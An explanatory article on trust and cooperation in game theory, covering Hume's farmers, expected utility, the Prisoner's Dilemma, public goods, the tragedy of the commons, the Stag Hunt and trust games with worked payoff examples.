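# Trust between autonomous agents: game-theoretic models of cooperation and the limits of expected-utility maximisation

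## What trust, expected utility and rational choice mean here

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue goals, and can be a person or a machine. Agents often do better by working together, but this tends to leave one agent vulnerable to another, at least for a while. Accepting that vulnerability takes trust, and an agent that will not accept it has to forgo the gain. Under the standard theory of rational choice, each agent should maximise its expected utility, and it is not obvious that such agents can trust one another.

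David Hume described the difficulty in 1740 with a story about two farmers. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, one farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit from working the two fields together, but they feel no kindness for each other and know it. The farmer with the later corn would have to help first, and expects the neighbour to have no reason to return the favour once the early corn is in. So neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

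Both farmers judge each other correctly. The farmer whose crop ripens later predicts that the other would not return his help, and a more intelligent farmer would make the same prediction sooner. Hume attributed the problem to timing. Two people can rarely finish helping each other at the same moment, so one has to help first and then depend on the other's gratitude.

### Trust and trustworthiness

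The late farmer is the trustor, the agent that would have to make itself vulnerable. The early farmer is the trustee, the agent that could then honour or exploit that vulnerability. This fits the 1998 definition of trust by Denise Rousseau and colleagues well. They defined it as a psychological state in which one intends to accept vulnerability based on "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, adopted the definition for machines in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018).

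An earlier paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the trustor, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last clause excludes cases where two employees work together smoothly because a powerful manager would punish either of them for harming the other. Mayer and colleagues count that as cooperation without trust, since neither employee runs much of a risk. *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) calls such cases coerced, and holds that voluntary cooperation does require trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment and are therefore unwilling to take the risk of bringing it.

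Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk from actually taking it. This matters in experiments because experimenters mostly observe behaviour. When a player hands over money, the experimenter infers trust, but the player might have been generous or enjoyed taking risks.

Mayer and colleagues condensed many earlier proposals about what makes a trustee trustworthy into three factors: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the relevant domain, so one may trust an engineer with the calculations but not with the client. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to this particular trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. If the principles didn't have to be acceptable, an agent that consistently pursued profit at any cost would have integrity. Each factor can be present without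 the others. For example, a potential mentor may know the company thoroughly and deal honestly with everyone, but lack benevolence toward a junior colleague and use the colleague's confession of a mistake in whatever way most helps the company.

Hume's farmers both have the ability to bring in corn, but they lack benevolence, which the story rules out, and any principle of returning favours. Game theory concentrates on failures of this sort, where the trustee could do what the trustor hopes for but has a reason not to. Trustworthiness in this narrower sense is the trustee's disposition to honour trust when exploiting it would benefit the trustee more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* opens by distinguishing trustworthiness, a property of the trustee, from trust, an attitude of the trustor. Either can exist without the other, so a trustworthy farmer still works alone if none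 of his neighbours trust him.

Annette Baier, whose *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) set the terms of the modern philosophical debate, would say that someone who "trusts" a rope merely relies on it. Trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will towards them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the philosopher Karen Jones held in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial".

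Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that we can trust objects as well as agents. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped asking whether it will hold, and feels something much sharper than disappointment if it fails. Nguyen accepts that one kind of trust applies only to agents, but argues that both kinds belong to one family.

Game theory needs only a less demanding distinction between relying on an object and trusting an agent, one that either side could accept. Whether a rope holds depends on its condition and the load on it, both of which a climber can inspect. A trustee also has interests of its own, and may notice that the trustor has become vulnerable and act on that. The trustor therefore has to consider what the trustee wants as well as what it can do.

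Philosophers disagree about how much the trustee's motive matters. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever motive keeps it low. For Russell Hardin, trustworthy people must also take the trustor's interests into account because they want the relationship to continue. Critics describe an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys daydreaming about them. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Baier's requirement of good will, by contrast, excludes too much, since people trust strangers without assuming that they have any particular good will. Game-theoretic models are closest to the risk-assessment views. They contain probabilities and payoffs but no separate term for good will, so a modeller who thinks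 that the trustee cares about the trustor has to include that care in the trustee's utility function.

### Expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since most actions can turn out in more than one way, the expected utility of an action is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

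EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here A is an action, the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The theory tells the agent to choose an action whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other. (Decision theorists disagree about how to read "if the agent does A" in cases where a choice is evidence of something that it does not cause. In ordinary cases the readings agree.)

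The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected-utility formula with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Suppose a second walker's utilities for the same three outcomes are 4, 2 and 8. Taking the umbrella now gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so this walker should leave it. Both walkers rank the outcomes in the same order, so the difference in their choices comes from the sizes of the gaps between the utilities.

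In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that utilities can be derived from an agent's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions of consistency. Suppose an agent can compare any two prospects, including gambles, and its preferences do not run in a circle. Suppose also that if it prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one. Finally, suppose that if it prefers one prospect to another, it still does so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. Then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

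An agent's utilities summarise which gambles it would accept. The first walker's 5 for carrying the umbrella is halfway between 0 and 10, so this walker finds carrying it exactly as good as an even chance of free hands or a soaking. The second walker's 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8, so a one-in-three chance of staying dry is enough. The forecast gives a 40 per cent chance of staying dry without the umbrella, so the first walker prefers to take it and the second prefers to leave it behind.

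Neither walker has to calculate anything. Rational agents "merely act as if" they maximised expected utility, according to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*. The conditions restrict the pattern of an agent's preferences, not what it may want. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners can meet every condition, and so can a parent who would die to save a child. Examples like these in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that a utility function need not be selfish, and the mathematics is the same whether it is or not.

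*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists four other problems for the theory: infinite values, goods that an agent cannot rank against each other, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. All four arise even for a single agent facing uncertainty, whereas the farmers' problem requires a second agent.

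### Games, dominant actions and Nash equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of two or more players, the actions open to each, and a utility for each player for every combination of actions. Another player may well care what the first one does and may be trying to predict it, whereas the weather is unaffected by whether the walker has an umbrella.

A player who has a dominant action does not need to predict what the others will do. An action is dominant if it gives the player more utility than any alternative, whatever the others do. If Hume's two farmers will never deal with each other again, staying at home on the second day is dominant for the early farmer, because working in the neighbour's field takes effort and brings nothing in return, whether or not the neighbour helped the day before. The late farmer can work this out in advance, and so loses confidence that the early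 farmer will help.

Many games have no dominant actions. When drivers choose a side of the road, for example, keeping right is best if others keep right, and keeping left is best if others keep left. For such games, game theorists use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone keeping right is an equilibrium because no driver gains by switching alone. Everyone keeping left is also an equilibrium, and both serve the drivers well.

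For the farmers, both staying at home is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by turning out alone, and the corn rots. Both would be far better off sharing the work on both days, but that is not an equilibrium, because the farmer whose corn is harvested first gains by staying at home on the second day. The definition requires only that the choices be stable, so an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known game in which the equilibrium is worse for both players than another outcome. Yet, as Kuipers describes the field, game theory accepts a set of choices as rational only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

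### Whose reward the utility counts

The argument that the harvest is lost assumes both that the early farmer maximises expected utility and that this utility includes only the early farmer's own gains and losses. Suppose a day's help means a loss of 2 for the helper and a gain of 6 for the neighbour. An early farmer who considers only personal gains and losses gets −2 from helping and 0 from staying at home, and so stays at home. One who also gives the neighbour's gain half weight gets −2 + 3 = 1 from helping, and so helps. Both follow the same rule of maximising utility. A late farmer who knew that the early farmer was of the second kind could safely help first.

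The claim that agents maximise expected utility can therefore be read in two ways. The broad claim is that agents maximise the expected value of some utility function. The narrow claim is that they maximise their own reward, such as money, points or fewer years in jail. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports only the broad claim, and only for agents with consistent preferences. The broad claim is nearly empty, because it predicts nothing about the farmers until someone specifies the utility function. The narrow claim does predict what they will do, so it can turn out to be false.

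Even the broad claim may leave out people's motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that describing a person's psychology requires three separate rankings, one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened by sympathy, and one for commitments, which may require acting against both. A farmer who helps because it would hurt to watch the neighbour's loss acts from sympathy, while one who helps reluctantly, because a favour calls for a return, acts from commitment. A single utility function can reproduce the behaviour of either farmer, but it doesn't show which motive is at work, and a trustor might want to know.

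Kuipers grants that a utility function can in principle express a dislike of inequality or a concern for everyone's welfare. In practice, however, sophisticated utilities are hard to implement, so designers typically use the agent's own expected reward instead, which is reasonable in a recreational game but much less so among members of a society. *Trust and Cooperation* contrasts utilitarianism, which aims at everyone's good, with game theory, where each decision-maker maximises "their own utility measure", and labels the latter egoism. The label does not follow, because an agent's own utility measure can give weight to other people, as the second early farmer's does.

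The distinction bears on a question that Kuipers has put to AI researchers since 2016. In the lecture slides *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, he describes robots that drive cars, keep the elderly company and look after children, and asks, "How can we trust them?" The question is pointed because the field's leading textbook defines a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. By 2022 Kuipers had extended his concern to people who make decisions using badly made game-theoretic models, and to the trust that a whole society relies on. The general question is whether a society can trust the agents that join it if their designers built them to maximise expected utility. This is a question about neighbours like Hume's early farmer if the agents maximise their own reward, but for expected-utility maximisers in general it is about which utility functions, in which games,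 would make it safe to go first.

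## One-shot dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods and the commons

Hume's farmers help one after the other, so only the farmer who goes first takes a risk. When everyone chooses at once, each agent risks cooperating while the others do not. A game is a social dilemma if individual incentives lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone than mutual cooperation. In the simplest social dilemmas, called one-shot, the players choose once and never meet again.

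### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The police hold two partners in crime in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers both the same deal. A prisoner who testifies against a silent partner goes free, while the partner serves four years. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves three. To cooperate here is to stay silent, which helps the partner, and to defect is to testify. Kuipers counts each year in jail as a utility of −1, which gives a prisoner these payoffs:

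| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = −1 | S = −4 |
| **Defect** | T = 0 | P = −3 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. Any game of this form in which T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the partner cooperates, a prisoner gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If the partner defects, the prisoner gets −4 by cooperating and −3 by defecting. Defecting saves a year in both cases, so it is dominant. The partner faces the same payoffs, so both defect and serve three years each, although they would have served only one each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, because in every other outcome at least one prisoner cooperates and would save a year by defecting.

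Defecting has the higher expected utility however likely the partner is to cooperate. If that probability is p, cooperating has an expected utility of −1 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 3p − 4, and defecting has 0 × p − 3 × (1 − p) = 3p − 3, which is always 1 higher. Kuipers writes that a prisoner who wants to reach the cooperative outcome must trust the partner to cooperate too. That is true, but trust isn't enough, because a prisoner who is certain of the partner's silence still saves a year by testifying. Each prisoner is both trustor and trustee, and neither is trustworthy with these utilities.

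According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs, not what the other wants or whether the other is rational. Letting the prisoners talk would not help unless their promises were binding or breaking one carried a penalty.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. They wanted to know whether people would learn to play a Nash equilibrium, so they persuaded two colleagues to play a hundred rounds. The colleagues cooperated in some rounds. Flood and Dresher thought the game was a counterexample to the idea that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions. John Nash replied that play over a hundred rounds did not show that defecting in a single round would be irrational. The mathematician Albert Tucker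 added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford, and the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957.

The same structure appears in ordinary trade. Suppose two people each own a cap worth 1 to them and value the other's cap at 2. If they swap, each has 2, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person has 0 and the other has both caps, worth 3. Keeping one's own cap is dominant, so even a mutually profitable exchange needs something to stop either party from taking the other's cap and giving nothing in return.

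The players do not have to be selfish either. Suppose two fundraisers want nothing for themselves, but one cares only about malaria and the other only about literacy. Each can run adverts that attract the other's donors but put some people off giving altogether. If the sums raised for each cause follow the order T > R > P > S, both fundraisers will run the adverts and both causes will raise less than if neither had. The proof works for any utilities in this order, whatever they represent. Prisoners who gave each other's years half weight, like the more generous of the two early farmers, would have utilities in a different order and would cooperate. This kind of change is discussed in a later section.

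### Public goods

Clean air and national defence benefit people who have paid nothing towards them. The public goods game is a simple model of this. Four players have 10 tokens each and may put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four players, including any who gave nothing.

If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each player ends with 20. If nobody gives, each keeps 10. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and pays each player 15. The contributors each end with 15, while the free rider, who also kept the original 10, ends with 25.

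To find the dominant action, suppose that the other three put in G tokens between them and that the fourth player puts in g. This player ends with

10 − g + 2(G + g)/4 = 10 + G/2 − g/2.

A player therefore loses half a token for each token they give, whatever the others do, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy. The table shows what a player ends up with after giving or keeping all 10 tokens, when each of the others also gives all or nothing.

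| Other players who give | Give 10 | Keep 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |

More generally, if n players share a pot that the experimenter multiplies by m, each contributed token returns m/n tokens to its giver and m tokens to the group as a whole. The game is a dilemma when m is between 1 and n. With 40 players and a pot that still doubles, a contributor gets back a twentieth of each token instead of half.

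A contributor in the public goods game is less exposed to defection than a silent prisoner. If one player free rides, the others still end up with 15 each, more than the 10 they would have had if nobody had contributed. A player who gives everything needs one other full contributor to break even and two to come out ahead. A silent prisoner whose partner testifies serves four years, one more than if both had testified. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the term "foul dealer" for a defector who leaves the others worse off than if everyone had defected, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defection in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is always of this sort.

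The proof also relies on every token bringing the same return, but many real goods come in full or not at all. If a proposal needs 13 votes and has 25 supporters, a supporter who knows that exactly 12 others will vote does better by voting too. Staying at home is therefore not dominant, although it is still tempting for supporters who don't know how many others will vote.

### Hardin's pasture and Gordon's fishery

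The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument of this type in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (*Science*, 1968), concluding that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." In his example, several herdsmen share a pasture that is open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the income from it, but the damage to the grass affects everyone's animals. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

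The economist William Forster Lloyd had made a more careful version of Hardin's argument in 1833, when he asked why the cattle on commons were so "puny and stunted" (quoted in Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau's 1996 book for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency). Lloyd wrote that a common, like an enclosed field, has a point beyond which it does not pay to add cattle, but that the common reaches it with more animals on the land. Hardin's herdsmen, by contrast, add animals "without limit". According to Stuart Banner, who traced the history of the idea, people had known it for centuries, and Hardin used it mainly to argue for population control.

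Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) report that H. Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott, two economists whom Hardin did not mention, usually get the credit for first stating the modern theory. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, asked why fisheries produced so little profit. If anyone may fish and running a boat has a fixed cost, newcomers will join as long as the average catch per boat is worth more than that cost. But part of each newcomer's catch would otherwise have gone to the other boats, so the total catch rises by less than the newcomer takes home. The fleet would earn most if boats stopped joining once the addition to the total catch no longer covered the cost of another boat. Instead, they keep joining until the average catch only just covers that cost and nobody makes a profit, which is why, Gordon wrote, "fishermen are not wealthy". Economists call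 the lost surplus rent.

Hardin and Gordon disagree about the cause. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, argues that Hardin wrongly blamed individual freedom and population growth in a finite world, whereas Gordon correctly identified the lack of any right to keep others out. Karpoff also quotes two American government biologists who reported on the Alaskan fisheries in 1919. A canner who cared about the future of the fishery could not protect it alone, because any fish he spared for spawning, they wrote, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

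Baland and Platteau distinguish open access, where anyone may enter, from common property, where a definite group may exclude outsiders. Keeping outsiders out would not solve the whole problem, because the group's members can still overuse what they share.

### A commons with four herders

Suppose that n herders share a pasture, and that the profit on each animal is 100 minus the total number grazing. Herds can include fractions, for example an animal that grazes for half the season. If one herder has x animals and the others have Y between them, that herder earns

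x × (100 − Y − x).

The profit is largest when x = (100 − Y)/2, halfway between 0 and 100 − Y, the two herd sizes that give zero profit. In an equilibrium where all n herders have equal herds, Y = (n − 1)x, so x = 100/(n + 1).

With four herders, each therefore grazes 20 animals. The total is 80, the profit per animal is 20 and each herder earns 400. The herders' combined profit from X animals is X × (100 − X), which peaks at 2,500 when X = 50. Each herder would then have 12.5 animals and earn 625 instead of 400.

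Hardin's reasoning explains why the herders don't stay at the best total of 50 animals. If one herder adds an animal, the profit per animal falls from 50 to 49. That herder now earns 13.5 × 49 = 661.5, a gain of 36.5, while the other three lose 37.5 between them. A herder who maximises only personal profit ignores the others' loss and adds the animal.

This game has no dominant action. A herder alone on the pasture should graze 50 animals, but only 20 if the others graze a total of 60, and none if they graze 100. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player can ignore the other's choice, but here each herder has to predict what the rest will do, and they reach the equilibrium only if their predictions are right. *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* (Roy Gardner, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, 1990) similarly describes the mathematics of overfishing as close to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma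 but not equivalent to it.

The textbook comparison between the commons and the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from limiting the herders' options. Baland and Platteau give an example with two herders who may each graze one animal or two. Each earns $5 if both graze one and $4 if both graze two. If they choose differently, the herder with two animals earns $6 and the other earns $3. Grazing two is dominant, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same happens with the four herders if each may choose only 12.5 animals or 20, since 20 is then better whatever the others do. If they can choose any number, no choice is dominant, but they still overgraze.

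Trust can even make an own-reward maximiser behave worse in this game. Suppose a herder believes that the other three will keep to 12.5 animals each. The herder then maximises profit by keeping 31.25 animals, compared with 20 in equilibrium. If the belief is correct, this herder earns about 977 and the others earn about 391 each, slightly less than the 400 each would earn if nobody showed restraint.

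The size of the loss depends on the number of herders:

| Herders | Animals in total | Profit per herder | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 80 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 900 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 |

Two herders lose only about a ninth of the best possible profit, while 99 lose almost all of it. A herder who owns a large share of the animals bears a large share of the damage, and so has more reason not to add another. As the number of herders grows, the number of animals approaches 100 and the profit approaches zero, which is Gordon's result for open access. Even then the herds stop growing, as Lloyd expected and Hardin did not, because an animal beyond the hundredth would lose money.

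Real fishing fleets have been far too large. Baland and Platteau cite a 1994 report in *The Economist* that Norway could cut its fleet by two-thirds, and Iceland and the European Community could cut theirs by 40 per cent, and still catch as much fish.

### What the proofs assume

These results prove that agents who maximise their own reward do badly in games with such payoffs if they choose once, independently and without binding agreements. They do not extend to all agents, or to all expected-utility maximisers.

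Binding agreements would change the outcome. Testifying saves a prisoner one year, so a contract with a penalty worse than one year in jail would keep both silent. A herder who breaks an agreement to keep only 12.5 animals gains about 352, so a fine of 352 for any breach would be enough to deter cheating, provided someone counts the animals and collects the fine. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop complained that economists had used "common property" to mean unrestricted access, even though institutions based on common property had managed resources well since prehistory. Ostrom's later field studies, described in another section, show how groups that share a resource make and enforce their rules.

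If the players will meet again, a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. And if a prisoner's partner is an exact copy who is bound to make the same choice, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and philosophers disagree about whether defecting is still rational.

These dilemmas also assume that everyone has to play. Suppose that either prisoner can call the game off, in which case both serve two years. Defection is then no longer dominant, because a prisoner who expects the partner to defect prefers two years to three. But the prisoners still can't reach the one-year sentence, because each is tempted to defect when expecting cooperation and calls the game off when expecting defection. Calling it off is an equilibrium, and it resembles Hume's farmers staying at home.

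In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers blames the bad outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma on "over-simplified modeling assumptions". This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the one-shot game to advise business partners who will deal with each other for years, but the proof still holds. If the payoffs include everything the players care about and the players choose only once, a more detailed model will give the same answer.

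In 2018, Kuipers made the stronger claim that maximising a self-interested utility function eliminates trust and cooperative solutions. This goes beyond what these games show, because agents that maximise only their own reward can cooperate in a game with slightly different payoffs.

### The Stag Hunt

The stag hunt takes its name from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In one common version, half a stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, while a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reward for mutual cooperation (4) is greater than the temptation to defect (3), so a hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does best by joining in.

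Hunting the stag together is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even if each hunter cares only about food. Hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium, but a worse one for both. If p is the probability that the other hunter will go for the stag, hunting the stag has an expected utility of 4p, while hunting a hare gives a certain 3. A hunter should therefore go for the stag if p is above 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and goes after a hare.

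In the Stag Hunt, only doubt prevents cooperation. Assuring a hunter that the other will cooperate solves the problem, but the same assurance gives a prisoner no reason to stay silent. Some critics, including the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, therefore think the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor model of cooperation, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium and the players could never solve the game. Which model fits depends on the situation. Baland and Platteau describe two users of a commons who keep to an old technique that earns them 2 each, although a new one would earn them 3 each if both adopted it. Neither gains by keeping the old technique while the other switches, so they are in a Stag Hunt and could solve their problem by talking.

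Doubt is a bigger obstacle in larger groups. Suppose a hunt needs ten people, with the same payoffs as before, and each independently turns up nine times in ten. The chance that all nine of a hunter's companions turn up is about 39 per cent, so the hunter should go after a hare. The stag is the better choice only if each companion turns up more than about 97 per cent of the time.

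## How trust itself is written as a game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player is both trustor and trustee. To study trust, game theorists separate the two roles by letting the players move in turn, as Hume's farmers do. The trustor moves first, and the trustee sees that move before choosing their own.

### The binary trust game

*Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) sets out the payoffs of a version of the trust game that the economist David Kreps published in 1990. If the trustor stays out, both players get $0. If the trustor trusts, the trustee can honour that trust, which gives each player $10, or exploit it, which gives the trustee $15 and costs the trustor $5.

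Game theorists solve such a game by starting from the last move. A trustee who maximises only personal reward prefers $15 to $10 and so exploits. The trustor foresees this and stays out, because trusting would lose $5. Both get $0, when both could have had $10 if the trustor had expected the trustee not to exploit. This solution is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which each player's plan is also the best one at points that play never reaches, such as the trustee's move here.

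Partha Dasgupta's example from 1988 has the same structure. A reliable car is worth 1 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is between the two. The salesman earns more by handing over the bad car. If he cares only about his earnings and the buyer knows this, the buyer walks away, and the salesman loses the sale even when he has a good car to offer.

*The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo, 2007) reduces all such games to three conditions. The trustor does worse by trusting someone who exploits trust than by staying out (exposure), but better by trusting someone who honours it (improvement). The trustee gains more by exploiting trust than by honouring it (temptation). Some writers add a fourth condition, that the trustee must do better than if the trustor had stayed out. Kreps's game meets this condition, but some cases of trust do not. For example,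 an escaped prisoner of war may trust a cottager to hide him, although the cottager would be safer if the prisoner had never knocked.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, describe the trust game as effectively a one-sided Prisoner's Dilemma. It is one-sided because only the trustee is tempted to defect. A trustor who is sure that the trustee will honour trust does best by trusting, just as a hunter in a stag hunt does best by going for the stag when sure that the other hunter will too.

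Letting the two prisoners choose in turn has the same effect. Suppose the second prisoner hears the first one's answer and will certainly testify if the first does. The first prisoner then gets three years for testifying, and for staying silent gets one year if the partner also stays silent and four if not. Certainty about the partner's silence was no reason to stay silent when the prisoners chose at the same moment, but it is now, because the partner's silence depends on the first prisoner's. But a partner who cares only about jail testifies even after hearing the first stay silent, so the first prisoner testifies too.

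### The investment game

In 1995 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe replaced the yes-or-no choices with amounts of money. They called their version the investment game, though most researchers now call it simply the trust game. The trustor has $10 and sends any part of it, s, to the trustee. The experimenter triples it on the way, and the trustee returns any amount r between 0 and 3s. The trustor ends with 10 − s + r, and the trustee gains 3s − r. (In the form that Edalat and Hossein Ghorban (2018), in *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games*, describe, the trustee starts with as much money as the trustor, which doesn't affect the solution.)

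Each dollar returned costs the trustee a dollar, so a trustee that maximises only its own reward returns nothing, however much it receives. A trustor who sends s dollars is then left with 10 − s, and does best by sending nothing. If the trustor sent everything, the two would have $30 to share instead of $10. In experiments, people usually do send and return something, as a later section describes.

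In Kreps's game, the two players' total is $20 if the trustee honours trust and $10 if not. In the investment game, however, the money sent triples whether or not the trustee returns any, so the total is largest when the trustor sends everything. As Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi point out, a generous trustor may therefore send money without expecting any of it back.

Partial transfers are also awkward to interpret. Suppose the trustor expects to get back a fixed fraction q of whatever arrives. Sending s then leaves

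10 − s + 3qs = 10 + (3q − 1)s.

A trustor who cares only about the average payoff should send all $10 if q is above a third, and nothing if it is below. Someone who sends $5 must have another motive, such as a dislike of risk.

### How likely the trustee must be to honour trust

The backward solution assumes that the trustor knows what the trustee wants. More often the trustor has only a probability to go on. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, treated placing trust as placing a bet. Let L be what the trustor loses, compared with staying out, if the trustee exploits, let G be what the trustor gains if the trustee honours trust, and let p be the probability of that. Trusting pays on average if

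p × G > (1 − p) × L.

Coleman wrote this as p/(1 − p) > L/G. Adding p × L to both sides of the first inequality and dividing by L + G gives a threshold for p itself:

p > L/(L + G).

In an example game, each player gets 10 if the trustor stays out and 15 if the trustee honours trust, while exploitation leaves the trustor with 8 and the trustee with 22. The trustor risks 2 to gain 5, so trusting has a higher expected payoff than staying out only if the probability that the trustee honours trust is above 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. At that probability, the expected payoff from trusting is 2/7 × 15 + 5/7 × 8 = 10, the same as staying out.

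The table applies the formula to other games. In the farmers' game, a day's help is again assumed to lower the helper's payoff by 2 and raise the neighbour's by 6. The last row is an example from Bacharach and colleagues. The trustor can make 100 alone from a business opportunity, or can tell someone who would make 200 from it and might hand back 150.

| Game | Trustor stays out | Trustee honours | Trustee exploits | Probability needed |
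|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game just described | 10 | 15 | 8 | 2/7 |
| Kreps's game | 0 | 10 | −5 | 1/3 |
| Hume's farmers | 0 | 4 | −2 | 1/3 |
| A car priced at 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 4/5 |
| The business opportunity | 100 | 150 | 0 | 2/3 |

Someone buying Dasgupta's car should buy only if the probability that it is reliable exceeds its price, whatever the price is.

The threshold depends only on the trustor's payoffs, so it would still be 2/7 if exploiting paid the trustee 1,000 instead of 22. But a sensible trustor would then lower p, since fewer trustees would resist 1,000.

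If the trustor knows that the trustee maximises only personal reward in a single game, p is 0 and the condition cannot be met. If the trustor is unsure, trusting can be the best choice even for an entirely selfish trustor. The difficulty therefore lies in explaining trustworthiness, because maximising one's own reward in a one-shot game is compatible with trusting but not with being trustworthy. Bacharach and colleagues likewise hold that trust needs no further explanation once there is reason to expect trustworthiness.

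Coleman took an example from a book about merchant bankers. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a bank in London, and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without cash. The manager arranged it within minutes and without a contract. The bank could lose £200,000 or gain future business of uncertain value. If that business was worth £10,000, the manager needed to be more than 95 per cent sure of repayment.

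In another of Coleman's cases, a farmer's hay baler broke when rain was on the way. A neighbour fetched a second farmer, a stranger, who baled the whole field and asked only for the cost of his petrol. The case resembles Hume's story, except that the harvest was saved. The second farmer risked an afternoon's work for the prospect of help later.

Third parties made both deals possible, and the formula can include their effects. The neighbour vouched for the first farmer, which raised p. The Amsterdam bank that paid the shipyard relied on Hambros to cover the debt if the shipowner defaulted, which reduced the bank's L by moving the risk to Hambros.

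Coleman added that trustors look for information to move their estimate of p away from the threshold, where the decision could go either way. In the game with payoffs of 10, 15 and 8, learning for certain what the trustee will do is worth 0.1 to a trustor who puts p at 95 per cent and 1 to a trustor who puts it at 50 per cent. The value reaches its maximum, about 1.4, at the threshold.

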